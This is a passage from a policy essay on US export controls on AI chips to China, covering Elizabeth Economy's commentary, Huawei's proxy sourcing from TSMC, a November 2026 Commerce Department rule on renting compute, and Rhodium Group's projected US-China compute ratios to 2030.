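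The dependence ITIF hopes for and the military gains Pottinger fears both require Chinese firms to buy the chips in large numbers, which Beijing can influence. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another of the Council's experts, expects Beijing to allow purchases as long as they are useful: China "buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow." That would give China most of the benefit of the chips without the lasting dependence. Huawei is already working on software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its own chips. It took the same approach with phones, keeping its operating system compatible with Android until it was ready to do without Android.

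### "Fortress China"

Economy spoke about de-risking again on 17 June 2026, as the G7 leaders ended a summit in France. In PBS's *China vs. the G7* (2026), Walter Isaacson asked her whether reducing dependence on China would make it harder to draw Beijing away from Russia and Iran. She didn't think so, because China aligned with those countries mainly for political and security reasons. She added that the US and other advanced democracies were "just playing catch up" with China, which had been de-risking its own economy "for a decade or more". She said Xi was trying to create a "fortress China", independent in food, energy and technology.

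This makes it harder for Beijing to complain that de-risking is hostile, since China is de-risking too. But it doesn't fully answer Beijing's complaint about chips. China's search for more suppliers of oil and gas resembles the American search for more suppliers of rare earths, which Economy called "imperative". Refusing to sell China an AI chip is closer to Beijing's withholding of rare earths, which she condemned as weaponizing trade. She could defend the chip controls by pointing to the chips' military uses, but she didn't discuss the comparison.

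She did mention export controls, among several areas where the G7 countries were broadly aligned but still had "a lot of work to be done". Isaacson then asked whether the West should confront and contain China or seek better relations. Economy described an approach of "tactical stability" alongside very fierce strategic competition, which she thought most of the G7 accepted and which roughly matched American policy. She wanted the US and China to keep talking through new boards on trade and investment, military channels and AI talks, but didn't expect this to change the relationship much.

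Economy returned to the subject that autumn, after Xi's visit to the White House. In GZERO Media's *How China sees the Trump administration* (2026), a clip from an interview with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, she explains that China sees an opening as Trump changes America's role in the world, but that it remains wary. Beijing's handling of Nvidia fits that description, since it accepted the truce but still told its companies to avoid American chips.

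On 5 October she recorded a podcast episode with Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research centre. The Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026) credits the discussion of the trade-offs of chip controls to him. Chorzempa divides the AI race into three races: to develop the most capable systems, to spread AI through the economy at home, and to spread it abroad. A chip like the H20 matters more for the second and third than for the first, because using AI widely takes a lot of inference. Restricting only training chips may therefore protect the American lead in the first race but weaken the US position in the other two.

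### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, Chinese AI companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them over the internet from data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, that had bought them legally. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, reports that data-centre operators now need a licence to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Companies also need one to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China.

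A third part of the rule tightens limits on Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. Huawei had used two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, as proxies to get parts for its AI chips from TSMC, which was not supposed to make them. These parts also made China's self-reliance harder to measure, because some of what looked like domestic production was Taiwanese. In 2025 the US government estimated Huawei's output for the year at 200,000 AI chips, but others projected 700,000 or more when they counted the parts from TSMC.

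The rule followed leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote and directed the new rule. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on the Entity List. Economy had named workarounds as one of the controls' weaknesses twenty months earlier, and the Megaspeed case suggests that the US government was partly responsible for the problem.

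On 13 November, three days before the rule came out, China warned against new chip controls, according to Political Wire's *China Warns Against New U.S. Export Controls On Chips* (2026), which quotes CBS News. Its commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" the day after the announcement, and Trump landed in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit a day later. Beijing's most obvious countermeasure would be to bring back the rare earth rules it suspended at Busan, which it could do by letting the truce expire on 10 January 2027. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the two sides might negotiate right up to the deadline.

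### A delay or a lasting lead

Economy had left open whether the controls would keep the best chips from China or only delay them. In a later CSIS paper, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can slow China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends that Washington pair narrow restrictions with steady investment in innovation. This is very close to Economy's position. In China, Premier Li Qiang and DeepSeek's chief executive have both named the shortage of Nvidia chips as a limit on the country's AI.

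Economy wanted to give the controls a couple of years, and that time has now passed. But Washington banned the H20, allowed it again, licensed the H200 and left the rental route open until November 2026, so nobody can say what the original rules would have done if the government had enforced them unchanged.

Rhodium Group looks forward instead, and estimates how the gap in compute would develop under two American policies. It divides the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. Suppose the US has 840 units in 2027. If Chinese firms can use 140, the ratio is 6x, and if they can use only 70, it is 12x. (ITIF's shares of data-centre capacity would give a ratio below 2x, so the two organisations are probably not counting the same equipment.)

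In the first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, but only through the big American cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences, which raises the 2027 ratio from 6x to 12x. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how well China's chip factories do.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
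|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

A falling ratio means only that China's compute is growing faster than that of the US, not that the US has less. Chinese firms would have about a third as much compute as the US has at home if the ratio were 3x, and about 6 percent as much if it were 17x.

These figures can help test the claim that controls backfire by speeding up indigenization. In the worst case for strict enforcement, it drives China to fast production, while selling chips would have kept production slow. Even then, the ratio in 2030 is 5x under both policies, and strict enforcement gives the US a larger lead in 2027. So on Rhodium Group's estimates, even if Economy is right that the controls make China invest more, that is not a reason to drop them before 2030. It is a better reason to worry about the years after that, when the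 ratio might keep falling.

The table also suggests that the debate has focused too much on Nvidia's sales. Under strict enforcement, it gives 17x if Chinese production is slow and 5x if it is fast, and production depends on chipmaking equipment. Trump's chip deals left the equipment controls in place, but Kelly and Hirson warn that if Washington loosens its own semiconductor controls to sell more to China, it will find it harder to persuade partners to keep theirs. That risk is a practical reason to work with allies, as Economy insists, even if the H200 sales turn out to have little direct effect.

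The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Anthropic, an American AI company, and many supporters of tighter controls think that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, and that the country in front at that point could gain a decisive lead. If so, the controls may only need to delay China by a few years. Huang expects such systems to be another step in AI's normal development. If he is right, the US would have to keep its lead for decades, and the research budgets that Economy worries about would matter more than any chip rule. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably not commit to either policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because Trump's technology advisers keep falling in and out of favour, while Beijing keeps building its own chips.
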